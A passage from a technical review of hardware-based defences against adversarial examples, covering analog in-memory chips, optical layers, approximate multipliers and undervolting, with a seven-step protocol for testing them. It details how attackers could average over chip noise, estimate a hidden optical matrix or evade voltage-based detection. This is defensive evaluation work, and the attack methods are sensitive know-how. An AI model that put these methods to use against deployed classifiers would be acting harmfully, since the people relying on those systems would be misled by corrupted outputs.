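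The researchers also argue that adversarial images made on one chip are specific to that chip and therefore useless for large-scale attacks, but their preprint reports no test on a second chip. Its main experiment suggests the opposite, because images made on a general model of the chip fooled the real chip about as often as they fooled the model. Averaging over many simulated chips could make such images transfer even better.

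The researchers tested two attacks that don't use gradients, Square Attack and OnePixel, which rules out the simple objection that the chip only defeats attacks that compute gradients. But noise can also mislead a search, and in the main experiment both attacks selected their changes using scores from the noisy chip model.

### Larger networks in simulation

Lammie and colleagues also simulated networks too large for the chip. One of them, which classified images of 10,000 species of plants and animals, was 60.09% accurate in software and 57.66% accurate on the chip model. Ranked by attack success rate, the platforms came in much the same order as on CIFAR-10.

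The other was RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, roughly 30 times as many as the chip can hold. It had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy was 86.20% in software, 85.72% after hardware-aware training, 82.69% on digital hardware and 81.96% on the chip model. The attack used gradients to find a probability distribution over altered texts, with a penalty for changing the meaning. Over a range of settings, it succeeded less often on the chip model than on the other platforms.

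The penalty did not always preserve the meaning. In one example, a character replies "Ah, ma foi, no!", which contradicts the statement that he agreed. The attack changed "no" to "mage", and the automatic similarity measure scored the new text 0.96 out of 1. The change removes the contradiction, so a model should change its answer, but the test would count that as a successful attack. This problem affects every platform and makes the success rates a poor measure of real errors. The preprint also mentions no averaging over the simulated noise, so the simulation has the same gap as the chip experiment.

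As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a reply or repeated the experiment on a chip. Le Gallo and colleagues' guide to IBM's simulation software describes a cloud service that includes access to physical analog hardware, so outsiders may not need their own chip. The hardware-in-the-loop version of PGD would need the inputs to every layer, which such a service may not provide, but OnePixel with averaged scores would need only the network's final output.

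## Optical processors, approximate circuits and lowered voltage

IBM's chip has both errors that repeat and noise that changes from run to run, but three other physical defences rely mainly on effects that repeat. One scatters light through a fixed material, another leaves parts out of an adder circuit, and the third runs a chip at too low a voltage. Averaging repeated runs does little against any of them, so they depend on the attacker not having the hardware, or a good copy of it, while preparing the attack.

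### A hidden optical layer

Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, put an optical processor inside an image classifier. Most of them worked at LightOn, the French company that offers the processor through its cloud service. In the version they attacked with gradients, the earlier layers of the network reduce each image to 512 bits, x. The processor scatters light carrying these bits through a material and measures the brightness at 8,000 points:

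$$m = |Ux|^2.$$

The material determines U, a matrix of random complex numbers. Nobody, including the defender, knows its entries, but the same bits always give the same result, apart from any measurement error. The classifier is therefore effectively deterministic, and the secrecy of U protects it.

U is fairly easy to replace, as Carlini and colleagues require of a defender's secret. Changing the wavelength of the light gives a new matrix, and the defender then only has to retrain the final classifier.

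The defender must also train the layers below the processor without knowing U. Backpropagation would multiply the error signal by the transpose of U. Cappelli and colleagues instead take the error e at the network's output and multiply it by a random matrix B of their own. The layer just below the processor, with weights W, then changes in proportion to

$$\delta W = -\left[(Be)\odot f'(a)\right]h^{T},$$

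where h is the layer's input, a is its weighted sum before the activation function f, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This method, direct feedback alignment, works because the weights gradually adapt until the random signal points roughly the right way.

An attacker can use the same feedback signal to change the image. Cappelli and colleagues tried this with 50 steps of PGD. They also tried BPDA, replacing the rounding to bits with a smooth function and U with an unrelated random matrix. BPDA did no better than the feedback signal, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the defended network was 20 to 40 points more accurate under attack than an ordinary one. But an unrelated matrix approximates the real layer poorly, so the test only shows how well an attacker does without trying to learn U.

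Two further tests didn't require U. The first was a search that used only the network's answers, with up to 15,000 queries per image. It succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image without the defence and on about 70% with it. Rounding to bits accounted for much of the difference, probably because small changes to the image often leave every bit the same, so the search stalls. In the second test, the attacker prepared CIFAR-10 images on a separate, ordinarily trained network. The defended network was 15 to 45 points more accurate on these images than an ordinary one. A network trained with the random feedback signal but no optics did even better, so the optical layer did not explain the gain. Cappelli and colleagues didn't try training the attacker's network with the random feedback signal, or on the defended network's own answers. This is a serious gap, because substitutes trained on the target's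 answers worked well against a simulated crossbar.

### Estimating the hidden matrix

An attacker with direct access to the processor can send it chosen bits and calculate the matrix U from the measured brightness. Cappelli and colleagues report that for 10,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs, this takes 72 minutes with a relative error of 32%, or 19 hours with an error of 8%. The time grows in proportion to the number of outputs and slightly faster than the number of inputs. The layer they attacked had only 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs, so by the same scaling, estimating its matrix would take about 12 seconds with a 32% error or just over three minutes with 8%, ignoring fixed overheads. A defender could hardly change the matrix often enough to prevent this. However, an attacker who sees only the classifier's final answers can't use this method.

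Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021), in *ROPUST*, acknowledge that the optical defence alone does worse than adversarial training. They therefore took nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and replaced the final classifier of each with an optical one. All nine became more robust under AutoAttack with BPDA. To study an attacker who knows part of U, they gave the attack a mixture of the true matrix and a random one:

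$$U' = \alpha U + (1-\alpha)R.$$

They varied α and the share of columns to which it applied. Robustness fell sharply once the attacker had even a crude estimate of U. They argue that real estimation methods don't provide such an estimate, because these methods reproduce the processor's outputs without recovering U.

That argument may underestimate the attacker, who needs a layer that behaves like the real one and has no use for the true entries. Suppose one row of U is (1 + i, 2). The row (−1 + i, 2i) looks quite different, but both give brightnesses of 2, 4 and 10 when the first bit, the second bit or both bits are on. The gradients agree too. For a row u, the gradient of the brightness is

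$$\nabla_x |u\cdot x|^2 = 2\,\mathrm{Re}\left(\overline{(u\cdot x)}\,u\right),$$

and multiplying u by any complex number of size 1 leaves it unchanged. An attack that used the estimated row in both places would therefore work as well as one with the true row. Similarity to U is the wrong measure of the attacker's knowledge.

An attacker may not need U. A white-box attacker knows the layers before the processor, which are digital. If the attacker can change a picture of a cat until its 512 bits match those of a picture that the network classifies as a dog, the processor must give the same output for both, so the network must classify the cat as a dog. Neither paper reports such an attack. It should be harder against the networks in *ROPUST*, whose earlier layers had adversarial training, than against the original defence.

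There is less evidence on photonic accelerators, which do a network's ordinary multiplications with light. *The Unlikely Hero* (Lu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents the imperfections of such chips as a built-in defender against "adversarial attacks", but its attacker flips bits in the stored weights rather than altering the input. Its method protects the most sensitive weights and replaces damaged ones, which restores a CIFAR-10 network to between 83% and 86.7% accuracy. The paper does not test whether a photonic chip's noise protects against altered images.

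### Multipliers that make mistakes

Approximate computing saves energy by using simpler circuits that sometimes give wrong results. In *Defensive Approximation*, Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues (2020) proposed it as a defence. They replaced the multipliers in a network's convolution layers with approximate ones and kept the trained weights.

A multiplier adds up many partial products using full adders, which add two bits, A and B, and a carry bit C from the previous column. The exact result is A + B + C. The approximate adder has only two buffers. It outputs B as the sum and A as the new carry, which counts double, so its result is B + 2A. The error is

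$$(B + 2A) - (A + B + C) = A - C.$$

The adder is right in four of the eight possible cases and off by one in the others. The multiplier's average relative error is 33%, but accuracy on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits fell only from 97.93% to 97.67%. In simulation, the multiplier used about half the energy of an exact one.

The formula for the adder has no random term, so a network built from these adders is as deterministic as one that uses rounding, and anyone who knows the circuit can reproduce every error. Guesmi and colleagues nevertheless call the errors hard to predict and contrast them with rounding, which they say gives a deterministic network that an attacker can reverse-engineer.

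They attacked the approximate network with images made on the exact network and with images made on a substitute trained on the approximate network's answers. The table shows the success rates of six of their eight attacks. All six succeeded on 100% of images against the exact network.

| Attack | MNIST, made on exact network | CIFAR-10, made on exact network | MNIST, made on substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
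| FGSM | 12% | 38% | 22% |
| PGD | 28% | 31% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1% | 17% | 0% |
| DeepFool | 17% | 35% | 25% |
| Boundary attack | 17% | 37% | 27% |
| HopSkipJump | 2% | 12% | 0% |

Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump, which look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, transferred worst to the approximate network, as Carlini–Wagner images had failed against random resizing. In the last column, single-step FGSM succeeded on 22% of images and PGD on none, which suggests that PGD overfitted to the substitute. An attacker could reduce this overfitting by attacking several substitutes at once.

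Guesmi and colleagues also considered an attacker with full access to the approximate network. Emulating the multiplier in software was so slow that each adversarial example took five to six days, so they ran only two attacks on a small number of images. The Euclidean distance each attack needed to fool the network rose by an average of 5.12 for DeepFool and 1.23 for Carlini–Wagner. An attack can find a distant adversarial example even when a closer one exists, and given the gap between the two figures, much of the DeepFool increase probably comes from its trouble with an irregular decision boundary. A real chip would remove the delay, since the approximate multiplier is faster than an exact one.

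They attribute the robustness to the network's higher confidence. The gap between the two highest probabilities exceeded 0.8 for 74.5% of test images on approximate hardware, compared with fewer than 20% on exact hardware. However, the approximate multiplier increases the magnitude of 96% of products. Scaling up all of a network's final scores raises its confidence without changing any label or decision boundary, so confidence is poor evidence of robustness. *Defending with Errors* (2022) repeats the claim that approximation protects networks and reports power savings of 50% to 88%.

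### When approximation makes things worse

Siddique and Hoque (2021), in *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether other approximate multipliers have the same effect. They prepared ten attacks on the exact network and ran them against an MNIST network using each of eight approximate 8-bit multipliers. The table gives accuracy under PGD for the exact multiplier and four of the approximate ones, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

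| Budget | Exact | 12N4 | JQQ | L40 | JV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% | 96% | 90% | 93% |
| 0.05 | 97% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.10 | 93% | 91% | 84% | 72% | 74% |
| 0.20 | 59% | 59% | 44% | 24% | 32% |

None of the eight approximate networks did better than the exact one at these budgets, even though the attacker made the images for the exact network and ignored the approximation. This mismatch normally favours the target, and attacking the approximate networks directly could only lower their figures. Siddique and Hoque did find an approximate multiplier that helped against PGD in a preliminary test, and on CIFAR-10 the approximate networks performed about as well as the exact one. These attacks are enough to support their conclusion, which is only that approximation doesn't always help.

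Their main result is weaker than it sounds. They report that one attack lowered an approximate network's accuracy by 53% and barely affected the exact network, and they attribute the loss to the L40 multiplier. But their detailed figures show that accuracy barely changed with L40 and fell from 93% to 45% with JV3. That is a loss of 48 points, and the 53 is the gap between JV3's 45% and the exact network's 98%. The attack also only reduces the picture's contrast, so the result is better evidence of how the network handles faint digits than of how it would withstand a determined attacker.

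The disagreement with Guesmi and colleagues probably comes from the circuits as well as the attacks. Guesmi and colleagues also found large differences between circuits: one attack transferred to their chosen approximate multiplier on 9% of images, but to a second, more accurate one on 42%. A defender would therefore have to test each circuit separately. This should be practical for 8-bit multipliers, because a table of 65,536 products describes each one completely, and a tester can use it to run the approximate network quickly in software. Siddique and Hoque did not attack the approximate networks directly, so the robustness of their best designs remains untested.

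### Running a chip at too low a voltage

Lowering a digital chip's supply voltage saves power but slows its signals. If some arrive too late, the chip computes with wrong bits. Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues (2021), in *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, proposed two ways to use these errors. The chip can classify an image at low voltage, where the errors may undo the attack, or classify it at both normal and low voltage and raise an alarm if the labels differ.

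The locations of the errors vary from chip to chip but stay the same on any one chip. Majumdar and colleagues rely on this to retrain the network briefly on each chip, so that it learns to tolerate that chip's errors. The errors are therefore more like a fixed programming error in a memristor crossbar than fresh noise.

They lowered the voltage of a real programmable chip, but the processor on the same supply kept crashing. All their robustness figures come from random bit flips that they injected, rather than from errors caused by low voltage. They injected these flips mostly in a software simulation, which they checked against injected errors on the chip.

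At one setting on ImageNet, the defence detected 96% to 100% of Carlini–Wagner images with small Euclidean perturbations and restored the right label for about 65%. It detected 70% of FGSM images and restored the right label for 10%. At the same setting, it falsely flagged about one in ten clean images. Again, the smallest perturbations were the easiest to undo. *DNNShield* (2022) confirms this pattern using Carlini–Wagner images that fool the network at different confidence levels. Approximation defences with a fixed error rate handled low- and medium-confidence images fairly well but failed to detect high-confidence ones, so an attacker can evade them by pushing images further past the decision boundary.

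Majumdar and colleagues tested two attackers who knew about the defence. The first added random noise to the model while preparing the image, and the second used another simulated device with its own pattern of errors. At an error rate of 0.2%, the defence detected 88% of the first attacker's images and 81% of the second's. At 2%, it detected all of them but also wrongly flagged about one in five clean images.

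Neither attacker could use the target device, although a phone or a car, the kind of product this defence is meant for, may well be in the attacker's hands. Majumdar and colleagues also describe no averaging over many error patterns, which would suit an attacker without the device. To avoid detection, the image must get the same wrong label at both voltages, so a suitable attack on a chosen label c would minimise

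$$L(x',c) + \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[L_{\omega}(x',c)\right],$$

where L is the loss at normal voltage and $L_\omega$ is the loss with error pattern ω. An attacker with the device could replace the average with that device's own errors. Without either test, the claim that undervolting resists attackers who know about it is untested, which does not make it false.

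## Testing hardware whose noise the defender does not set

An attack on an undervolted chip, or on any analog chip, can use that chip's own errors or average over many error patterns. It should average over whatever will be redrawn between building the attack and using it, and hold fixed whatever will stay the same.

### What to average and what to hold fixed

Let a stand for the errors that will stay the same and b for those that will be redrawn. The attacker knows or can measure a, and looks for the image x′ that maximises

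$$\mathbb{E}_{b}\left[\ell(x',a,b)\right].$$

Holding b fixed as well produces an image that works for one draw and fails on the next, as happened with the 21 fixed patterns used against random resizing. Averaging over a is a mistake in the other direction, because the attacker then looks for an image that also works on chips that are not the target. On average this can't raise the loss further than a separate attack on each chip:

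$$\max_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a,b}\left[\ell(x',a,b)\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{a}\left[\max_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_{b}\left[\ell(x',a,b)\right]\right].$$

A test that averages over every source of noise can therefore overstate how well a chip resists attacks by its owner. The table applies the rule to three attacks.

| Source of error | One known chip, attacked now | A fleet of chips | One known chip, attacked a week later |
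|---|---|---|---|
| Programming error | Hold fixed | Average | Hold fixed |
| Voltage loss in the wires | Hold fixed | Recalculate for each simulated chip | Hold fixed |
| Slow read noise | Hold fixed | Average | Average |
| Fast read noise and converter noise | Average | Average | Average |
| Drift | Hold fixed | Average over likely ages | Predict, then average over the uncertainty |

The same weights and inputs always give the same voltage loss, as Luquin, Mackin and colleagues (2025) stress in *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing*. The loss is easy to mistake for random noise because it depends on all the inputs and conductances in a column, which makes it look irregular. Luquin and colleagues also found that training with simple Gaussian noise prepares a network well for read noise and rounding but less well for voltage loss. The chip model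 of Lammie and colleagues treats voltage loss as random, so an attack prepared on that model averages over the loss when it should hold it fixed.

An attacker targeting a fleet has to average over chips as well as over repeated runs. IBM's *Source code for aihwkit.inference.noise.pcm* contains a noise model fitted to real phase-change devices. For a weight near the top of the conductance range, it gives a programming error with a standard deviation of 4.2% and, a day after programming, read noise of 4.5%. About half of the variance therefore comes from programming error, which is specific to each chip. If the other half is fresh on every run, 100 runs on one chip leave 50.5% of the variance, ten runs on each of ten chips leave 5.5%, and one run on each of 100 chips leaves 1%. The attacker doesn't need to own 100 chips, because a simulation can draw new programming errors each time.

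Chips in a fleet may also differ in how noisy they are. *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (Wang, Borras and colleagues, 2025) trains networks for this by drawing a new noise strength as well as new noise. An attacker could do the same when averaging.

If an attacker builds an image and uses it a week later, the effect of drift depends on the chip's age. Drift follows a power law, so its effect depends on the ratio between the chip's age when the image is used and its age when the image was built. In IBM's model, the exponent for high conductances averages 0.049 and varies between devices with a standard deviation of 0.008. If the attacker builds the image one day after programming, conductances fall by about 10% on average over the following week, and differences between devices leave a spread of 1.7% after rescaling. If the chip is only an hour old when the attacker builds the image, the spread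 is 4.1%, nearly as large as the read noise. If it is a year old, the spread is below 0.02%, so drift gives an old chip practically no protection.

The attacker can also predict some of the drift. Measuring a conductance at two ages $t_1$ and $t_2$ gives an estimate of that device's exponent:

$$\hat{\nu} = \frac{\ln(G_1/G_2)}{\ln(t_2/t_1)}.$$

If the measurements are taken one hour and one day after programming, and each is accurate to 1%, the estimate has an error of about 0.0044, roughly half the natural spread. Lammie and colleagues note that an attacker who sees only the network's outputs can't correct for drift without knowing when the chip was programmed.

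The attack must also allow for recalibration. When Joshi and colleagues left drift uncorrected, a CIFAR-10 network fell to 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing, within about 1,000 seconds. Rescaling each layer's outputs kept accuracy above 92.6% for a day. Using 2,600 images to re-estimate the mean and variance of the values inside the network kept accuracy above 93.5%. These corrections bring the chip closer to the network the defender trained. If the attacker knows that network, recalibration probably makes an attack prepared in advance more reliable.

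### Why averaging can stall

Averaging n independent repeats divides the variance by n. If a share ρ of the variance comes from noise that is the same in all the repeats, the remaining share is

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}.$$

With ρ = 20%, averaging 100 repeats leaves 20.8% of the variance, compared with 1% if the repeats were independent. More repeats can't bring it below 20%, so even a million reduce the variance no more than five independent draws would. For the pixel used earlier to illustrate sample size, 100 correlated draws would give the gradient the right sign 67% of the time instead of 98%.

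This matters only if the shared noise will have changed by the time the attacker uses the image. If the attacker submits the image immediately, the slow noise is still there, and under the rule the attacker should hold it fixed. Whether averaging stalls therefore depends on how long the repeats take, T, and how long the attacker then waits before using the image, Δ.

Measured read noise gives an idea of the size of the problem. Phase-change devices have 1/f noise, in which every tenfold range of frequencies contributes the same variance. IBM's model puts the standard deviation of the read noise, relative to the conductance, at

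$$\sigma(t) = Q\sqrt{\ln\frac{t+t_r}{2t_r}},$$

where t is the time since programming, $t_r$ is 250 nanoseconds, the length of the pulse that reads the device, and Q depends on the conductance. IBM's *Inference and PCM Statistical Model* explains that the calibration used measurements on an array of a million devices.

Fluctuations slower than T are nearly the same in every repeat. Those slower than Δ are still there when the attacker uses the image. The harmful ones lie between the two, and as a share of all the noise that will be redrawn they make up about

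$$\rho \approx \frac{\ln(\Delta/T)}{\ln(\Delta/2t_r)}.$$

The table shows this share for read noise alone.

| Time taken by the repeats | Used an hour later | Used a day later | Used a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 67% | 71% | 73% |
| 1 second | 36% | 44% | 48% |
| 100 seconds | 16% | 26% | 31% |

A shared portion of 20% is therefore ordinary for these devices. For small errors, the gradient's deviation is roughly proportional to the weights' deviation, so similar shares should apply to the gradient. The true shares could be higher, since Joshi and colleagues observed noise with a steeper spectrum, 1/f^1.21. If that held over the whole frequency range, the 26% in the table would become 76%. Fast noise from the converters would lower the shares.

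The tester can avoid this by spreading the repeats out in time, which needn't take any longer. Suppose the tester attacks 1,000 images, using 100 steps per image, 30 repeats per step and one run per second. If the tester finishes each image before starting the next, each attack is exposed to the slow noise of a single 50-minute period. If the tester instead takes one step on every image before taking the next step on any of them, each image gets a 30-second burst about every eight hours. The slow noise then differs from step to step, and the steps average it out, just as small PGD steps average out mild noise.

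Simulations have a version of the same problem. The chip model used by Lammie and colleagues draws new read and output noise once per mini-batch, the group of images that the software processes together. If a tester puts 100 copies of an image into one batch, they all get the same noise, so averaging has no effect. Lammie and colleagues attacked one image at a time, which avoids the problem.

### The test, step by step

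The tester should first write down what the attacker knows, can access and wants. In *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026) find that device studies often report noise or robustness without stating these assumptions. The test then has seven steps.

1. Measure the noise by type. Send the same inputs through the chip in bursts of n runs, on several days. If the variance within a burst is $s_w^2$ and the variance of the burst averages is $s_b^2$, the slow noise has a variance of about $s_b^2 - s_w^2/n$. The gap between the long-run average and the exact result is fixed error. If fixed error dominates, the chip is close to a deterministic network with altered weights, and averaging will add little to an attack.

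2. Choose the success criterion. If it is one error in k tries, also choose their timing. Take an extreme case in which slow noise alone decides the answer, and an image fools the chip in 30% of its slow states. Ten tries within a second then succeed 30% of the time, while ten tries far enough apart succeed 97% of the time.

3. Attack the chip with 1, 10 and 100 repeats per step, and add steps too, until the success rate stops rising. With 1,000 images, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points, so small rises mean little. If success climbs with the number of repeats, the single-repeat result overstated the chip's robustness. If it doesn't, the noise may be mild or the repeats may share too much of it, and spreading them over a day will help to tell which.

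4. Prepare attack images on an exact digital copy and run them on the chip. If they succeed more often than images built on the chip, something is wrong with the chip attack, probably its gradients. If they succeed less often, the attack built on the chip is making use of the chip's particular errors. As with the crossbars that Roy and colleagues simulated, an attacker may submit both kinds of image, so the tester should count an image as vulnerable if either works.

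5. Switch the noise off in simulation, one type at a time. IBM's code has separate multipliers for programming error, read noise and drift. Build one set of images with the noise on and another with it off, and test both sets without noise. If the first set does much worse, noise has interfered with the search. If images built without noise work on the noiseless model but fail on the noisy one, the noise undoes those particular perturbations. An attack averaged over many draws then shows whether better ones exist.

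6. Compare the chip with a digital model of equal clean accuracy that had the same hardware-aware training. The training has to match because Joksas and colleagues link it to better robustness under attack. One way to match the accuracy is to add a fixed random error to the digital weights, increase it until clean accuracy falls to the chip's level, and repeat with several draws. The attacker can compute exact gradients for such a model. If the chip's robust accuracy is no higher, its noise has given no protection beyond what the training and the fixed error provide.

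7. Save every attack image and test it again with new draws, on several days. If the success rate falls, lucky draws had inflated it, or the images depended on noise that has since changed. If the claim is that attacks don't transfer between chips, test the saved images on a second chip as well.

Steps 2 and 3 also need a baseline, because noise alone makes the network misclassify some images. In *Input Loss Curvature as a Predictor of Sample Vulnerability to Hardware-Noise*, Sharma, Ravikumar and colleagues (2026) simulated analog hardware and counted the unaltered images that failed on it but that the digital network classified correctly. They sorted the images by the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the loss gradient changes when the image changes slightly. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 0.14% of images failed in the tenth with the least curvature and 3.4% in the tenth with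 the most. For a ResNet-50, the figures were 2.67% and 29.74%.

If a classifier has a 3% chance of getting an unaltered image wrong on each try, it has a 60% chance of getting it wrong at least once in 30 independent tries. An attack success rate that counts any error in 30 tries therefore means little without the same figure for unaltered images. The tester should also use the same images on every platform, because some images are much more easily misclassified than others.

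Sharma and colleagues also show how to separate the causes in simulation. Without retraining, they tested all eight on/off combinations of rounding at the converters, static weight noise, and a combined model of programming error, read noise and drift. More sharply curved images failed more often with each source of error.

### What the test costs

An attack on 1,000 images with 100 steps and 30 repeats per step needs 3 million runs of the chip. At one run per second, that takes 35 days. Comparing 1, 10 and 100 repeats per step on all 1,000 images would need 11.1 million runs, or 128 days. On 100 images, the comparison takes 13 days and has a standard error of up to five percentage points, which is precise enough to choose the number of repeats for the main attack. Retesting 1,000 saved images with 50 runs each takes 14 hours.

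A faster interface to the chip would help a great deal, since the main attack takes 50 minutes at one run per millisecond. But the repeats for a step then take only 0.03 seconds, so they share much of their read noise. If the attacker uses the image a day later, 57% of the read noise that will have changed by then is the same in every repeat. Alternating between images spreads each image's steps over the full 50 minutes and reduces the shared portion to about 13%.

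A test that lasts 35 days has the opposite problem, because the chip ages during the test. If the tester programs the chip one day before starting, IBM's model predicts that differences in drift will change high conductances by 2.9% relative to each other during the test. Waiting a month before starting reduces the predicted change to 0.6%. Reprogramming the chip partway through would be worse, because it would replace the programming errors that are supposed to stay fixed during the attack.

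The tester can save runs on the chip by preparing each attack's starting image in simulation and using the chip only for the last steps. Stopping at the first error also saves runs, but it favours images that fooled the chip by chance. It is safer to stop only once an image fools the chip on most of a fresh set of noise draws.

### Noise that changes over a chip's life

Because the owner of an analog chip doesn't set its noise, a test result applies only to the noise present during the test.

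Temperature is one cause of change, and Joshi and colleagues call the conductance changes due to ambient temperature a critical issue for any analog in-memory hardware. *Temperature sensitivity of analog in memory computing using phase change memory* reports measurements of temperature effects and drift on 10,000 devices. *Effect of Temperature on Analog Memristor in Neuromorphic Computing*, by Huang, Hopkins and colleagues, reports that ambient temperature could lower the accuracy of a network that used a different technology, a tantalum-oxide memristor made by Intel.

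Good circuits can limit such effects. *An embedded PCM Peripheral Unit adding Analog MAC In Memory Computing Feature* describes a test chip that compensates for drift. Its multiplications lost less than 1% of their accuracy after 24 hours at 85 °C. This stability helps both the owner and an attacker who prepares images in advance.

Wang and colleagues added simulated noise to the values passed between layers and found that networks trained at one noise strength were less accurate at others. Over the range they tested, conventional noisy training achieved 72.3% of the best possible result on CIFAR-10 and 38.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Varying the noise strength during training raised these figures to 97.3% and 89.9%. The study did not test attacks, but a network that stays accurate at every noise strength would make it easier to run a chip with less noise, and so with less of any protection the noise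 provides.

Read noise rises only modestly as a chip ages. For high conductances, IBM's model gives 3.4% one second after programming, 4.5% after a day and 5.0% after a year. Most of that increase comes in the first day, and the chip is least noisy just after programming. Reprogramming resets the noise but also produces new programming errors, so adversarial images made for that chip may stop working. An attacker with access to the hardware can measure the new errors and make new images.

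Manufacturers are also working to remove the noise. Joshi and colleagues put the effective precision of their phase-change devices at roughly 4 bits, or 16 levels. *Benchmarking stochasticity behind reproducibility* (2024) describes oxide memristors that reached 11 bits, or 2,048 levels, after their makers suppressed the internal fluctuations. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) claims 14 bits, with read noise of 80.54 nanosiemens at the maximum conductance of 5.90 millisiemens, or about 0.0014%. If devices like these reach commercial chips, read noise will provide almost no protection against attacks.

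Designers can also reduce the noise of existing devices. *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* (Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys several methods, including splitting each weight across several devices and using error-correcting codes. *Memristor-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* proposes running each layer several times and passing the average of its outputs to the next layer. This improves accuracy if the average weights are the intended ones, since averaging does not remove fixed errors. It also removes fresh noise, much as an attacker's averaging does, so an owner who adopts it for accuracy loses much of any protection that depended on that noise.

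An attacker with physical access might change the noise directly. Sorrentino and colleagues describe attacks that manipulate a chip's voltage or fire a laser at it, usually to cause faults and extract secrets, which is a different task from reducing noise. Cooling the chip is the simplest way to reduce noise, but it seems to have little effect on thermal noise. The standard deviation of a resistor's thermal noise is proportional to the square root of the absolute temperature, so cooling a chip from 27 °C to −23 °C lowers it by only 9%. Keeping the temperature and supply voltage steady may help an attacker more, because measurements of the chip then stay valid for longer.

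The owner therefore needs to test at the lowest noise level the chip is likely to reach, and to test again when the noise changes. Rerunning the saved attack images is a quick first check. If they succeed more often than before, the chip has probably become less noisy and the robust accuracy measured earlier no longer holds. If they succeed less often, the owner still has to build new images, because the chip may have changed just enough to make the old ones fail.
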